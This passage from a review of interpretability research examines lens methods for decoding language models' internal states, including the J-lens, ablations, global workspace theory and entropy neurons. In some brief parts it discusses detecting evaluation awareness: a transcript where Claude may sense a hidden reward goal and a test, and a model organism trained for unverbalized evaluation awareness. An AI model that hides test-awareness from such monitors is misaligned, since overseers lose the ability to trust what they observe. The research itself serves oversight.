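The group nevertheless found information about the letters in early and middle layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the state, and tested it on words left out of its training data. They then used the logit lens and activation patching to look for where the models lost the answer.

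1. Run a prompt and store its internal states.
2. Run a corrupted version, with a different word or letter, which calls for a different count.
3. Replace one state in the corrupted run with the stored one, and see how far the original answer comes back.

The measure of success is

restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the logit of the original prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers. A share of 1 means the replacement fully restores the preference for the correct count. A negative share means it pushes the model further from the correct count. Negative shares came mostly from the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers, and sometimes from attention heads in the last layer. The pattern held in models from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, and in both base and instruction-tuned models.

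Datta and colleagues conclude that models frequently work out the correct count and then suppress it. Both parts of this conclusion go somewhat beyond the evidence. A probe can recover a count from information about a word's letters even if the model never combined that information into an answer. And a late layer that pushed toward "1" for every word would appear to suppress the correct count whenever it was 2 or 3, as it is in two-thirds of the prompts. Checking whether the same components help when the correct count is 1 could distinguish suppression from a constant push toward "1".

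The patching also used only prompts on which the model already favored the correct count. Since accuracy was near chance, the model must have favored it by luck on some of them.

Even when a lens recovers the correct answer halfway through a model, that answer may have no effect on what the model finally writes, because later layers can outweigh it.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

Most of the experiments on Claude so far edit words that the researchers chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a less targeted test, which removes the strongest token directions, whatever words they represent. At each position, and at each layer in a chosen range, the researchers find the ten most active J-lens directions and remove the state's projection onto each of them. They exempt any token among the model's ten most likely outputs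 in an unedited run, because removing it might only stop the model from saying what it was about to say. The test has light, medium and heavy versions, which cover different ranges of layers.

Sonnet 4.5 normally gets almost all two-hop questions right, but heavy ablation reduces its accuracy to near zero. The ablation disturbs next-word predictions far less than two-hop answers at most positions in documents like the model's pretraining data.

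Where removing the token directions does disturb ordinary text, the model tends to lose a conclusion about the context. In one example, the continuation depends on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In another, it depends on whether the passage treats an imaging technique as a medical tool or as physics. The ablated model still produces fluent and plausible text, but the text is generic.

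The researchers then ran fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

| Result on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Falls well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop facts, translation, writing sonnets |
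| Depends on the format | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), which survive much better when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly |

The mathematics result is the most persuasive entry in this table because the problems are the same in both formats. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can read it from the text instead of keeping track of it internally. The written solutions are also longer, which gives the ablated model more chances to make a mistake. If the ablation simply made long answers less accurate, the written format should have done worse.

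The researchers explain the rest of the table by arguing that the robust tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, while the fragile ones need the model to build an abstract description of the context and generate something from it. But MMLU and TriviaQA both rely heavily on recalling facts, and one is robust while the other is fragile.

A simpler difference between the two groups is that in all five robust tasks the prompt contains the answer or the model chooses from a few labels, while most of the fragile tasks require the model to produce words it hasn't been given. With a damaged state, the model may still be able to recognise the right answer among four options but not to produce it without them.

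The rule for sparing tokens could widen this difference. It protects words that the model is about to output, but perhaps not words that it will need later. In a trivia question, the ablation could therefore remove the answer while the model is still processing the question. Running the same trivia questions in both formats would help test this. If the model could still answer them as multiple choice but not as open questions, the effect of the ablation would seem to depend more on whether the model has to produce an answer than on whether the task requires flexible thought.

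A fair control must also disrupt the model about as much as the ablation does. The researchers' control with random directions is weak because ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream carry on average only about 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length. The ablation, by contrast, targets the ten most active token directions. They use stricter controls, with edits matched in size, when they study descriptions of experience.

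Dehaene and Naccache report an early result that avoids the problem of different answer formats. The model is given sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end. With no words in between, the ablated model completes the sequence normally. With longer gaps, the ablation impairs it. The output is the same single word either way, so the difference must come from the gap. They call this result preliminary, and a longer gap may also make the task hard enough that any damage to the model would impair performance.

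### Fewer feelings in the prose

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests whether the ablation changes how Claude describes experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 ordinarily uses the language of sensation and feeling. After the ablation, it still writes fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style.

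The researchers used a mild version of the edit, removing ten directions between layers 38 and 54, because removing more or editing later layers tended to make the text incoherent. Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its style changed at all, so the results come from Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A grader model made three yes-or-no judgments of each response, and their average was the response's score for experiential language. The score dropped sharply in all three models, but stayed near normal under control edits of the same size at the same layers and positions.

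These controls show that the change of style isn't a general effect of disturbing the model by that amount, but they don't explain why it happens. In the unedited narrations, "thinking" is in the top ten decoded words at 58 percent of the positions and layers examined, "thoughts" at 23 percent and "feeling" at 17 percent. The ablation removes the strongest token directions, so it often removes these. By definition, each J-lens direction makes its word more likely now or later, so a text with less of this vocabulary is roughly what one would expect.

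A stricter control would remove equally active token directions unrelated to thought or feeling. If the prose still became flat, that would count against the explanation based on vocabulary.

The ablation seems to affect how Claude writes about experience in general, not only how it describes itself. When Claude describes somebody opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years, the ablated version reads more like a log of events. In short stories, the ablation reduces experiential language but lowers the grader's rating of the writing only a little. Direct questions such as "What's it like to be you, right now?" produce a smaller change. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

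### A shared workspace?

The researchers use global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, to explain which tasks fail without the token directions and which still work. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation, and a person is unaware of most of what they do. Information becomes conscious, meaning that the person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Practised operations can run in their own circuits without going through the workspace.

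In Anthropic's account, Claude uses token directions in the J-space to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the prompt calls for. Routine tasks, such as wrapping lines, use separate routes. This would explain why the "Spanish" direction matters for choosing an author but not for continuing a text in Spanish.

Another claim of the theory is that the workspace can hold only a little at a time. To test this, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of them were among the top 25 decoded tokens at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read only the first few items. When the list moved on to colours, the animal words dropped out of the top 25 within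 a few words.

The model therefore seems to represent the category, which also activates the directions for its members, so a long list of decoded words may reflect a single idea. This also weakens one of Dehaene and Naccache's objections, that the 25 or so token directions active at once far exceed the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They suspect, though, that many of the 25 are facets of the same thing.

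Dehaene and Naccache are especially well placed to judge the comparison because they spent decades developing the neuronal version of the theory. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". But they also have a stake in the theory's success, and they worked closely with Anthropic's team, which turned some of their suggestions into experiments for the study. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary. Their arguments may still be right, but their support is less independent than the word "external" implies.

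They are also specific about where the comparison falls short.

- In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden jump to a strong, widespread response. Their first draft said that the study had not shown this. The later experiment with blended country names goes some way toward it, but they still regard the limits on what the model can hold at once as uncertain.
- Their theory predicts brain cells specialised for the workspace, with long connections across the cortex. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.
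- The brain keeps a thought going through feedback loops. Within one pass, a transformer only sends information forward. They accept that successive layers, and the model's reading of its own output, may partly make up for this.

The second of these concerns how a workspace is built and has little bearing on what it does. The third matters more, because a model without loops has to write something down to continue a computation past its last layer. That fits the arithmetic result, where the ablation did less harm when Claude wrote out its steps.

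The comparison with a workspace has another gap. A workspace connects separate processors, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence that the rest of Claude is divided into such processors.

 

Even without separate processors, many later operations could read the same format. The swaps support this weaker claim well for countries but hardly at all for number words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that its results fit attention schema theory as well as global workspace theory. Attention schema theory holds that a system reports from a simplified model of its own attention, so we would expect "thinking" and "imagine" to appear in the readout alongside "orange", and they do. Recurrent processing theory requires feedback loops, so at face value it rules out an ordinary transformer. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, who wrote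 another of the invited commentaries with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, had earlier led a survey of what several such theories imply for AI systems. Checking the results against several theories is sensible here because Anthropic designed its experiments around the predictions of one.

### What makes a task automatic?

The explanation is weakest where it sorts tasks into flexible and automatic ones. The researchers call a task automatic when it can proceed without the token directions, and they suggest that automaticity in a language model could be defined this way. That definition would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the token directions, so the claim is informative only if we can tell beforehand which tasks are automatic. The researchers say that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and that they can't predict the result for an arbitrary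 task.

Their own results show that it would be hard to predict which tasks go on without the token directions. They list one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem automatic, but swapping country directions nearly always changed the answers to prompts like "The capital of France is", which require one step of recall.

The two findings are compatible because a swap shows that a direction can redirect a task, while an ablation shows whether the task depends on that direction. A model may be able to find the capital of France from several sources, including the word "France" in the prompt, and still change its answer when a researcher swaps the token direction. Whether recall counts as automatic therefore depends on whether the researcher swaps or ablates the direction.

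Arithmetic is also hard to classify. In the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is the result of tripling 21 and adding 7. There is no obvious reason why adding 4 and 17 would be more practised than doubling 21.

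But as with the number words, the swaps of 4 and 17 may have failed because the token directions do not capture how the model represents these numbers. A task that looks independent of token directions may therefore depend on a concept that the lens does not detect.

Researchers could avoid this circularity by controlling how much practice a model gets. They could invent a two-step rule that appears nowhere in the training data, train a model on it, and repeat the swaps and ablations at intervals. If the workspace account is right, the new task should depend on token directions at first, then less and less with practice. Researchers would have to keep the editing the same throughout and use a probe to confirm that the model still computes the intermediate step. If the dependence stayed just as strong after long practice, practice would not be what takes a task out of the workspace, and the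 account would need another criterion for which tasks belong there.

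## When does a decoded word misdescribe what the model represents?

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for every vector, including vectors that represent nothing a word could name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of an SAE feature for the loop variable in code that counts down. The tokens that the J-lens ranks highest for this feature have nothing to do with loops. The scores, unlike the ranking alone, suggest that these tokens are unreliable, because no token stands out from the rest and the excess kurtosis of the scores is only 0.3. For a feature that represents numerical limits, the excess kurtosis is 20.9, and the top tokens are "limits" and its variants in several languages.

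Many misleading readouts are harder to catch because their words are relevant to the text.

### Animals the model has not read

A decoded word can be relevant and still mislead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in its experiment with 80-word lists, the readout after a single word, "shark", already includes "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Claude hasn't yet read these words, so it can't be remembering them, and a decoded "whale" need not mean that it represents a whale.

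Unrelated words drop out of the readout after the model reads a few more items. But when the researchers built lists from four blocks of 20 words, with one category per block, each category's words stayed in the readout until the next block began. These words therefore drop out because a new category begins, not because of how long ago the model read them.

Decoding a category can produce the names of its members, as a hypothetical example shows. The first coordinate of a state represents being a sea animal, the second represents what is specific to whales, and the third represents what is specific to sharks. The token directions are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "whale" and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for "shark".

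- A state that represents only the category, (1, 0, 0), gives both words a score of 0.8.
- A state that represents a whale, (0.8, 0.6, 0), gives "whale" a score of 1 and "shark" a score of 0.64.

"Whale" scores well in both cases, so its lead over other sea animals tells us more than its presence in the list.

Decomposing the state into a few token directions usually removes near-duplicates, but it doesn't help here. The non-negative sum closest to the category state is about 0.49 of whale plus 0.49 of shark, although the state contains nothing specific to either. One animal's direction accounts for 64 percent of the state's squared length. Ten animal directions built in the same way would account for 95 percent, so the fit improves as the decomposition adds animals that the state doesn't specifically represent.

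The lens might also show the name of the category, such as "animal", but the distance between token vectors isn't enough to tell which word is broader. Ma and Wolfinger found this for "Dogs" in the output layer of Phi-2. They treat each token as the region of final states where it scores highest, and a category as several of these regions joined together. Each region also has a weight that depends on the length of the token's unembedding row, and these weights helped to show which terms include which.

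The safest reading of a list of related words is the theme they share. When Anthropic's researchers had an AI agent investigate transcripts with the J-lens, they told it to look for a family of words instead of one exact term.

### Words in pieces

A decoded word can mislead when one concept needs several tokens. In a J-lens readout, "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model's instructions) appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to connect them. Someone who notices only "injection" might think of medicine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this first among the J-lens's limitations and notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens share it.

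The J-lens is hard to extend to phrases because a model predicts the second token of a phrase only after the first is in the text. Calculating how a state affects the probability of the whole phrase therefore requires sampling the earlier tokens. Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's pieces would be simpler, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this didn't help on multi-hop prompts with longer intermediates.

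Models appear to assemble word pieces into whole words. Llama 2 7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that at the last token of such words, and of names such as "Neil Young", information about the individual tokens fades rapidly in the early layers. They interpret this as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole.

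Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence in *From Tokens to Words*. They took the internal state at the last token of a multi-token word and fed it back to the model as an ordinary input vector. The model treated it as the complete word, although it had never received such a vector in training. A model can therefore have a usable representation of "northeastern" even though a token lens has no label for it.

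The template lens gets a direction for a whole word from passages that stop just before it. This fixes the problem of word fragments but introduces other errors. A small set of words ranks high on many transcripts where they are irrelevant. The researchers filter these words out, but admit that this is not a principled solution. The template lens's final-layer readout is also less reliable than the J-lens's. When the template vocabulary includes the word Claude is about to write, that word reaches the top ten only 67 percent of the time.

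The oracle lens, which describes a state with short phrases, can be more explicit than either. In the Tylenol example, where a user reports a dangerous dose, it produces "this dosage be toxic". At most tokens, its phrases look like text that could come next, but at periods, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often read like comments on the situation.

A phrase alone doesn't show which of these it is. The researchers checked by sampling the model's continuations at positions where a phrase looked like a comment. These contained only ordinary next text, such as the rest of a line of code, so those phrases weren't simply predictions of what Claude would write.

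### Who is the nurse?

Even a complete list of correct words can leave out how they fit together. Suppose a model reads "Anna is a nurse and Ben is a pilot". If a later state were just the sum of four token directions, it would be

h = v_Anna + v_Ben + v_nurse + v_pilot

and "Anna is a pilot and Ben is a nurse" would give exactly the same sum. A model that can answer "What is Anna's job?" must keep something more than this. Researchers call it binding, the link between a thing and its properties.

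Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families mark these links with extra vectors. In the example, the states at "Anna" and "nurse" would carry one mark, and those at "Ben" and "pilot" another. When the researchers swapped the marks, the models answered as though each person had the other's property. The marks don't correspond to words, so a token readout would contain all four correct words but not show which person has which job.

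Such marks work because the words are at separate positions. If the model added everything together at one position, the sum would contain each mark twice in both versions of the sentence, so the sum would lose the link again. To distinguish two people at a single position, a model has to store their properties in different ways.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model represents the names and traits of the entity under discussion in one "slot" and those of an entity mentioned earlier in another. The model could use only the current entity's slot to answer explicit questions. If a lens also reads only that slot, then a list that includes "nurse" but not "pilot" might only show that Anna, the nurse, is the current topic.

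A decoded word for a feeling or intention may not identify who has it. The same study cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, another character or the AI assistant. When "grief" ranks high as Claude reads about a bereavement, the word could refer to the user's grief or to the sympathy Claude is about to express.

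Decoding to pictures can reveal relationships that a list of decoded words leaves out. Goswami and Bompilwar describe the Diffusion Lens, which Toker and colleagues (2024) built to turn the intermediate states of an image generator's text encoder into images. When a prompt combines several concepts, images from the early layers show the objects but not in the right relation, while later layers represent the relation more accurately. These encoders differ from the language models discussed here, but the result shows that a state can contain the right objects before it captures how they are arranged.

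### Why do number words swap badly?

Swapping token directions redirected the model's answers to 42 of 48 questions about countries and none of 48 about number words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two possible explanations. The model may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't quite match those for their tokens, so the lens reads slightly the wrong direction.

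Number directions don't always fail. In the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swaps of the intermediate results worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their effect depended on which result the researchers replaced.

| Swap | Answer that becomes much more likely | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 to 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |

The same new number leads to two different answers, so later layers must be calculating with it. Swapping the final 7 raised the probability of the matching answer, but 49 remained the most probable. The swaps of 4 and 17 failed, even though the decomposition included "seventeen".

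The model therefore uses number directions for results it computes, but perhaps not for numbers in its input. One reason may be that it represents numbers partly by range. One of the study's transcoder features responds when either number in a sum ends in 80 to 85. Another responds when both numbers fall within certain ranges, and promotes an approximate sum. If a number's representation is spread over several such ranges, swapping two token directions might change too little of it.

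Researchers might be able to tell the two explanations apart by looking for the number representation without the lens. They could average the model's states over many prompts containing "three", do the same for "five", and add the difference to the model's states on a new prompt. If one edit changed the answers to many questions, the model would have a shared representation of the number that the token direction misses. If each question needed its own edit, the model would more likely be handling the number separately for each task.

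The researchers also suggest that the model partly merges "plus" and "7" into a single operation, as it seems to do with "times two". But "add seven" has no single-word name like "doubled", so the lens might not show the operation even if the model represents it along one direction.

A decoded number can also be close to the right one but wrong. For example, the entries grouped with 21 include 26 and 29. The researchers attribute this to the decomposition picking the best match at each layer for a representation that is still forming, so it may pick a nearby number first and the right one a few layers later.

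### Fragments, translations and stray words

Some tokens look like complete words but are the start of longer ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the transcoder feature for "amour" promotes "am" in several scripts, and "am" on its own might look like the English verb. The feature for "jeu" (game) promotes the letter j in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic scripts, so a decoded Arabic letter presumably doesn't mean that the model is about to write in Arabic.

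For the same reason, a foreign word in a readout is weak evidence about the language the model is using. The input side of the feature for French "eau" also decodes to words for water in Portuguese, Catalan and Russian. Translations of one word that appear together suggest their shared meaning.

Ambiguous words are harder to interpret because all their meanings may fit the conversation. "Fictional" could mean that Claude suspects a test scenario, or that the user is discussing a novel. The researchers suggest having a language model read the context and filter out the innocent cases. This would help, but the result would then depend partly on the second model's interpretation.

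A word may also rank high for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a commenter's claim that token frequency partly explains J-lens output. In the post's tests, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer. Even after a refit on 150 text sequences, it ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at most layers. The tests used GPT-2, a small, old model on which the logit lens was already known to work well, so they are weak evidence about Claude. The post is still a good reason to check any new lens on unrelated text and discount words that rank high everywhere.

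Some readouts make no sense, even outside the noisy early layers. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They haven't measured how common such readouts are, so published examples give a better idea of how clear a readout can be than of how clear it usually is.

### Finding "damn" in a long list

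With so many words to choose from, a reader can easily find one that seems meaningful after the fact. The clearest case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the thought-suppression test, where "damn" and words beginning with "fail" appeared in most of the post-trained model's trials.

A word counted if it reached the top five at any token of the copied sentence and any sampled layer from 38 to 92. If the sentence has ten tokens and there are fourteen sampled layers, each trial produces 140 lists of five words. If each list independently had a 1 percent chance of containing a word that sounded like a reaction, about three-quarters of trials would contain at least one such word by chance.

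But chance doesn't explain the result. The words never appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept, even though they searched just as many places. The words were also much rarer in the base model, so they clearly have something to do with both the instruction and post-training.

It is much less certain that Claude is registering its failure to suppress the thought. The J-lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, now or later. People who are told not to think of an elephant often reply that they just did, and "damn" could be part of that reply, without the model checking its own state. "Damn" also appeared in some of the base model's trials, which fits this explanation, since that model would have learned such exchanges from ordinary text.

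An experiment could test this by keeping the instruction but removing the forbidden concept's direction while Claude copies the sentence. If "damn" remained in the readout after the concept had gone, it would probably be a response to the instruction. If "damn" disappeared too, but stayed when an unrelated direction was removed, the researchers' interpretation would be more plausible.

Choosing the words and layers in advance makes readouts more trustworthy. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for a model organism, which is a model trained to have a behaviour that researchers want to study. It adds up the J-lens probabilities of fixed groups of words, including Anthropic's own list and a control list, and measures how well each total predicts the behaviour. The layers come from the range Anthropic had already published, so the researchers couldn't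 pick the ones that worked best.

The same caution applies to the workspace hypothesis, which is built on the readouts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says the hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known.

### Readers that answer in sentences

A list of tokens can include "Anna" and "nurse", but it cannot express that Anna is the nurse. Several methods therefore use a language model to describe an internal state in sentences, which can express such relations.

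Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, decodes a model's internal state by inserting it into an inspection prompt, which a model then continues. In an example from Goswami and Bompilwar, the state is taken while a model reads "UK" and replaces the representation of a placeholder x in the inspection prompt. The continuation identifies the UK as a country. The method needs no training, but a wrong answer may come from the original model, the reading model or the inspection prompt. Goswami and Bompilwar suggest trying the same state in several reading models.

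Other methods train a network to read the model's internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-lens with two of them, question-answering oracles and natural-language autoencoders. An oracle learns from labelled examples to answer questions about states. An autoencoder has two networks, one that describes a state in words and another trained to rebuild the state from the description.

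| Reader | How it turns a state into text | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | A model continues a prompt that contains the state | The words may come from the prompt or the reading model |
| Question-answering oracle | A trained model answers questions about the state | It may give a likely answer whatever the state contains |
| Natural-language autoencoder | One network describes the state and another rebuilds it | The two may develop a code whose plain meaning is false |
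| Oracle lens | One network proposes phrases, and a frozen network turns them into directions that should add up to the state | It leaves much of the state undescribed |

A simple way to check an oracle's answer is to ask the same question about a state from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question.

An autoencoder's two networks train together, so they can reconstruct a state accurately even when the description passed between them is wrong. For example, "the user is tired" could become their signal for buggy code. The second network would rebuild the state correctly, but a person reading the description would be misled. The oracle lens reduces this risk by training its reconstructing network first and then freezing it, so the network can't adapt to invented details, but it reconstructs the state considerably less accurately.

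Anthropic's researchers compared the methods by giving an agent eighteen claims to judge about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The agent could consult J-lens readouts, autoencoder descriptions or SAE features. A language model scored each verdict out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and clearly worse on two.

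In one of these, the user shows Claude a function that rewards even numbers, then asks for a random odd number. Claude answers 42. The J-lens scored 4.5 here and the autoencoder 10. One claim was about whether Claude registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being evaluated. The J-lens gave words such as "reward" and "contestant", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. The words were relevant to the claim but didn't show how the reward, the answer and the suspected test were connected.

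The other comparison shows why the autoencoder's high scores should be interpreted cautiously. A user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude replies in Russian. According to the autoencoder, Claude represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no words specific to Russian that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points.

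But the benchmark took its correct answers from the earlier autoencoder study, so the autoencoder was partly graded against its own findings. The J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder may have reported one that wasn't there. If a separate probe found a direction for Russian speakers, researchers could help settle this by removing that direction from the words before "vodka" and checking whether Claude still replied in Russian.

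## What happens in the parts of the residual stream that no token names?

Claude can break lines at the right column even when the J-lens decodes no number word, so it must keep the count along directions that the J-lens doesn't match to words. By one measure, token directions leave out most of the residual stream. About 25 of them are active at once in Claude's middle layers, and together they explain at most 10 percent of the variance in its states beyond what random directions would explain.

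### How much do the words cover?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* approximates each state with a non-negative sum of K token directions. Each added direction improves the fit by less than the one before. The researchers repeat the procedure with an equally large set of random directions and define occupancy as the K at which adding another token direction improves the fit less than adding another random one. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers and then rises to a median of about 25, although it varies with the context.

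The comparison with random directions matters because the best few directions in a very large set will partly fit almost any vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a single random direction accounts on average for about 0.02 percent of a vector's squared length, but the best of 100,000 accounts for nearly 0.5 percent by chance.

Variance here is the average squared distance between a state and the mean state. At each of five middle layers, the researchers set K to the median occupancy, measure the share of variance that token directions explain, and subtract the share that random directions explain. The difference never exceeds 10 percent of the variance.

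The other 90 percent includes noise, whatever the random directions explain equally well, and perhaps parts of concepts whose token directions are slightly inaccurate, so not all of it is content that lacks a word.

Variance is also a poor measure of information. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is +1 in French text and −1 in English text, and another is +10 in code and −10 in prose. If the two values of each coordinate are equally common, both coordinates carry one bit, but the second has 100 times the variance of the first. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. We can therefore learn little about how much the token directions matter from their small share of the variance. In the swap experiments, the small J-space part of a concept redirected answers about as well as the token directions themselves.

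### Features without a name

The researchers apply the J-lens to SAE features to see what lies outside the J-space. They decode the direction each feature writes and measure the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few tokens score far from the rest. At layer 50 on the 100-point scale, most of a million features have low kurtosis, with a long tail of high values.

A feature that simply makes the model output one particular token also has a peaked readout, so a high value alone doesn't place a feature in the J-space. The researchers therefore exclude a feature if its top ten decoded words include the next token in the text more than 10 percent of the time when the feature is most active. The share of all features that survive this exclusion and pass the threshold peaks at about 15 percent, so the large majority fall outside the J-space at every depth.

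The researchers describe the features with the lowest values as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. Their examples include the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and the section headers of papers formatted in Markdown. A model needs this information to continue a text properly but would seldom have reason to mention it.

The sorting is biased, though, because a feature gets a high value only if its meaning maps onto a few tokens. An abstract idea without a short name could be grouped with the bookkeeping features. Sparse autoencoders are also imperfect, and one feature may combine nameable and unnameable content.

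Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows more directly what the unnamed part contains. Claude reads a JavaScript function after being told to imagine that the code is in Python. At the tokens of the code, the researchers measure the J-lens scores of words such as "python" and the output of a probe. The probe is the difference between the average states for real Python and for other code, with its 25 best-fitting J-lens directions removed.

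They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each category. Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations, but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of decoded words.

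So Claude can have "python" in its readout while the unnamed part of its state still represents JavaScript. This is probably useful, since a model that overwrote its record of the text whenever someone asked it to imagine something would soon lose information about what it was reading. But the researchers built the probe from real examples, so it may respond to features such as Python's punctuation, which an instruction can't change. Claude might also represent the imagined Python along other unnamed directions that the probe doesn't measure.

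### Confidence without a word

An unnamed direction can also affect the output without any later layer having to interpret it. The simplest case involves the final normalization, which the earlier examples with cat, dog and run left out. Many models use root-mean-square normalization, which divides the state by

r = √(average of the squared coordinates)

Let the token vectors be cat (1, 0, 0), dog (0.6, 0.8, 0) and run (0, 1, 0). The third coordinate is zero in all of them, so it names no token. These are the results for two states that differ only in that coordinate:

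| State | r | Logits of cat, dog, run | Probabilities of cat, dog, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 1.19 | 1.68, 1.34, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.14 |
| (2, 0.5, 5) | 3.12 | 0.64, 0.51, 0.16 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |

Before normalization, the inner products with the three token vectors are 2, 1.6 and 0.5 in both cases. The third coordinate makes the second state longer, so normalization divides it by a number 2.6 times as large. All the logits and the gaps between them shrink by that factor, which makes the probabilities more equal.

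Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 1.43 to 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. Cat is still the most likely token, but its probability is lower. A lens gives the same ranked list for both states, even though the third coordinate makes up 85 percent of the second state's squared length.

### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models regulate their confidence this way. They studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward block and had puzzled earlier researchers. These neurons have large output weights even though training penalises large weights, so they presumably do something useful. Yet their output barely affects the differences between logits.

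The unembedding matrix explains this. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix scales inputs along it. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions. The singular values are close to zero from about the 755th onward, so around a dozen directions of the residual stream have almost no direct effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

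The model has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, yet a dozen of those dimensions contribute almost nothing directly to any token's score. The model can use these directions to change the length of its residual vector without favouring any word.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed (loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability). They measured this once normally and once with the normalization's scaling factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the scaling factor was held fixed, which means much of their effect goes through the normalization. In the example above, holding r fixed would remove the third coordinate's effect entirely.

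The group found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2, removing them changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most likely token.

The researchers tested the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each given twice in a row. The model predicts the second copy with much more confidence because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and repeat what came next. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy, the output's entropy fell by as much as 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

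Disabling three induction heads together brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy, so it apparently responds to the repetition that those heads detect. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. After the token "Mes", for example, GPT-2 small wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

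The same group found a different kind of neuron, called token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common words, which the model otherwise predicts more often than their frequency warrants, and so brings its predictions closer to overall word frequencies. A lens would decode this neuron's direction as a list of words, even though the direction doesn't correspond to any particular word. A readout full of very rare or very common tokens may therefore reflect confidence more than any topic.

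### A place to put unused attention

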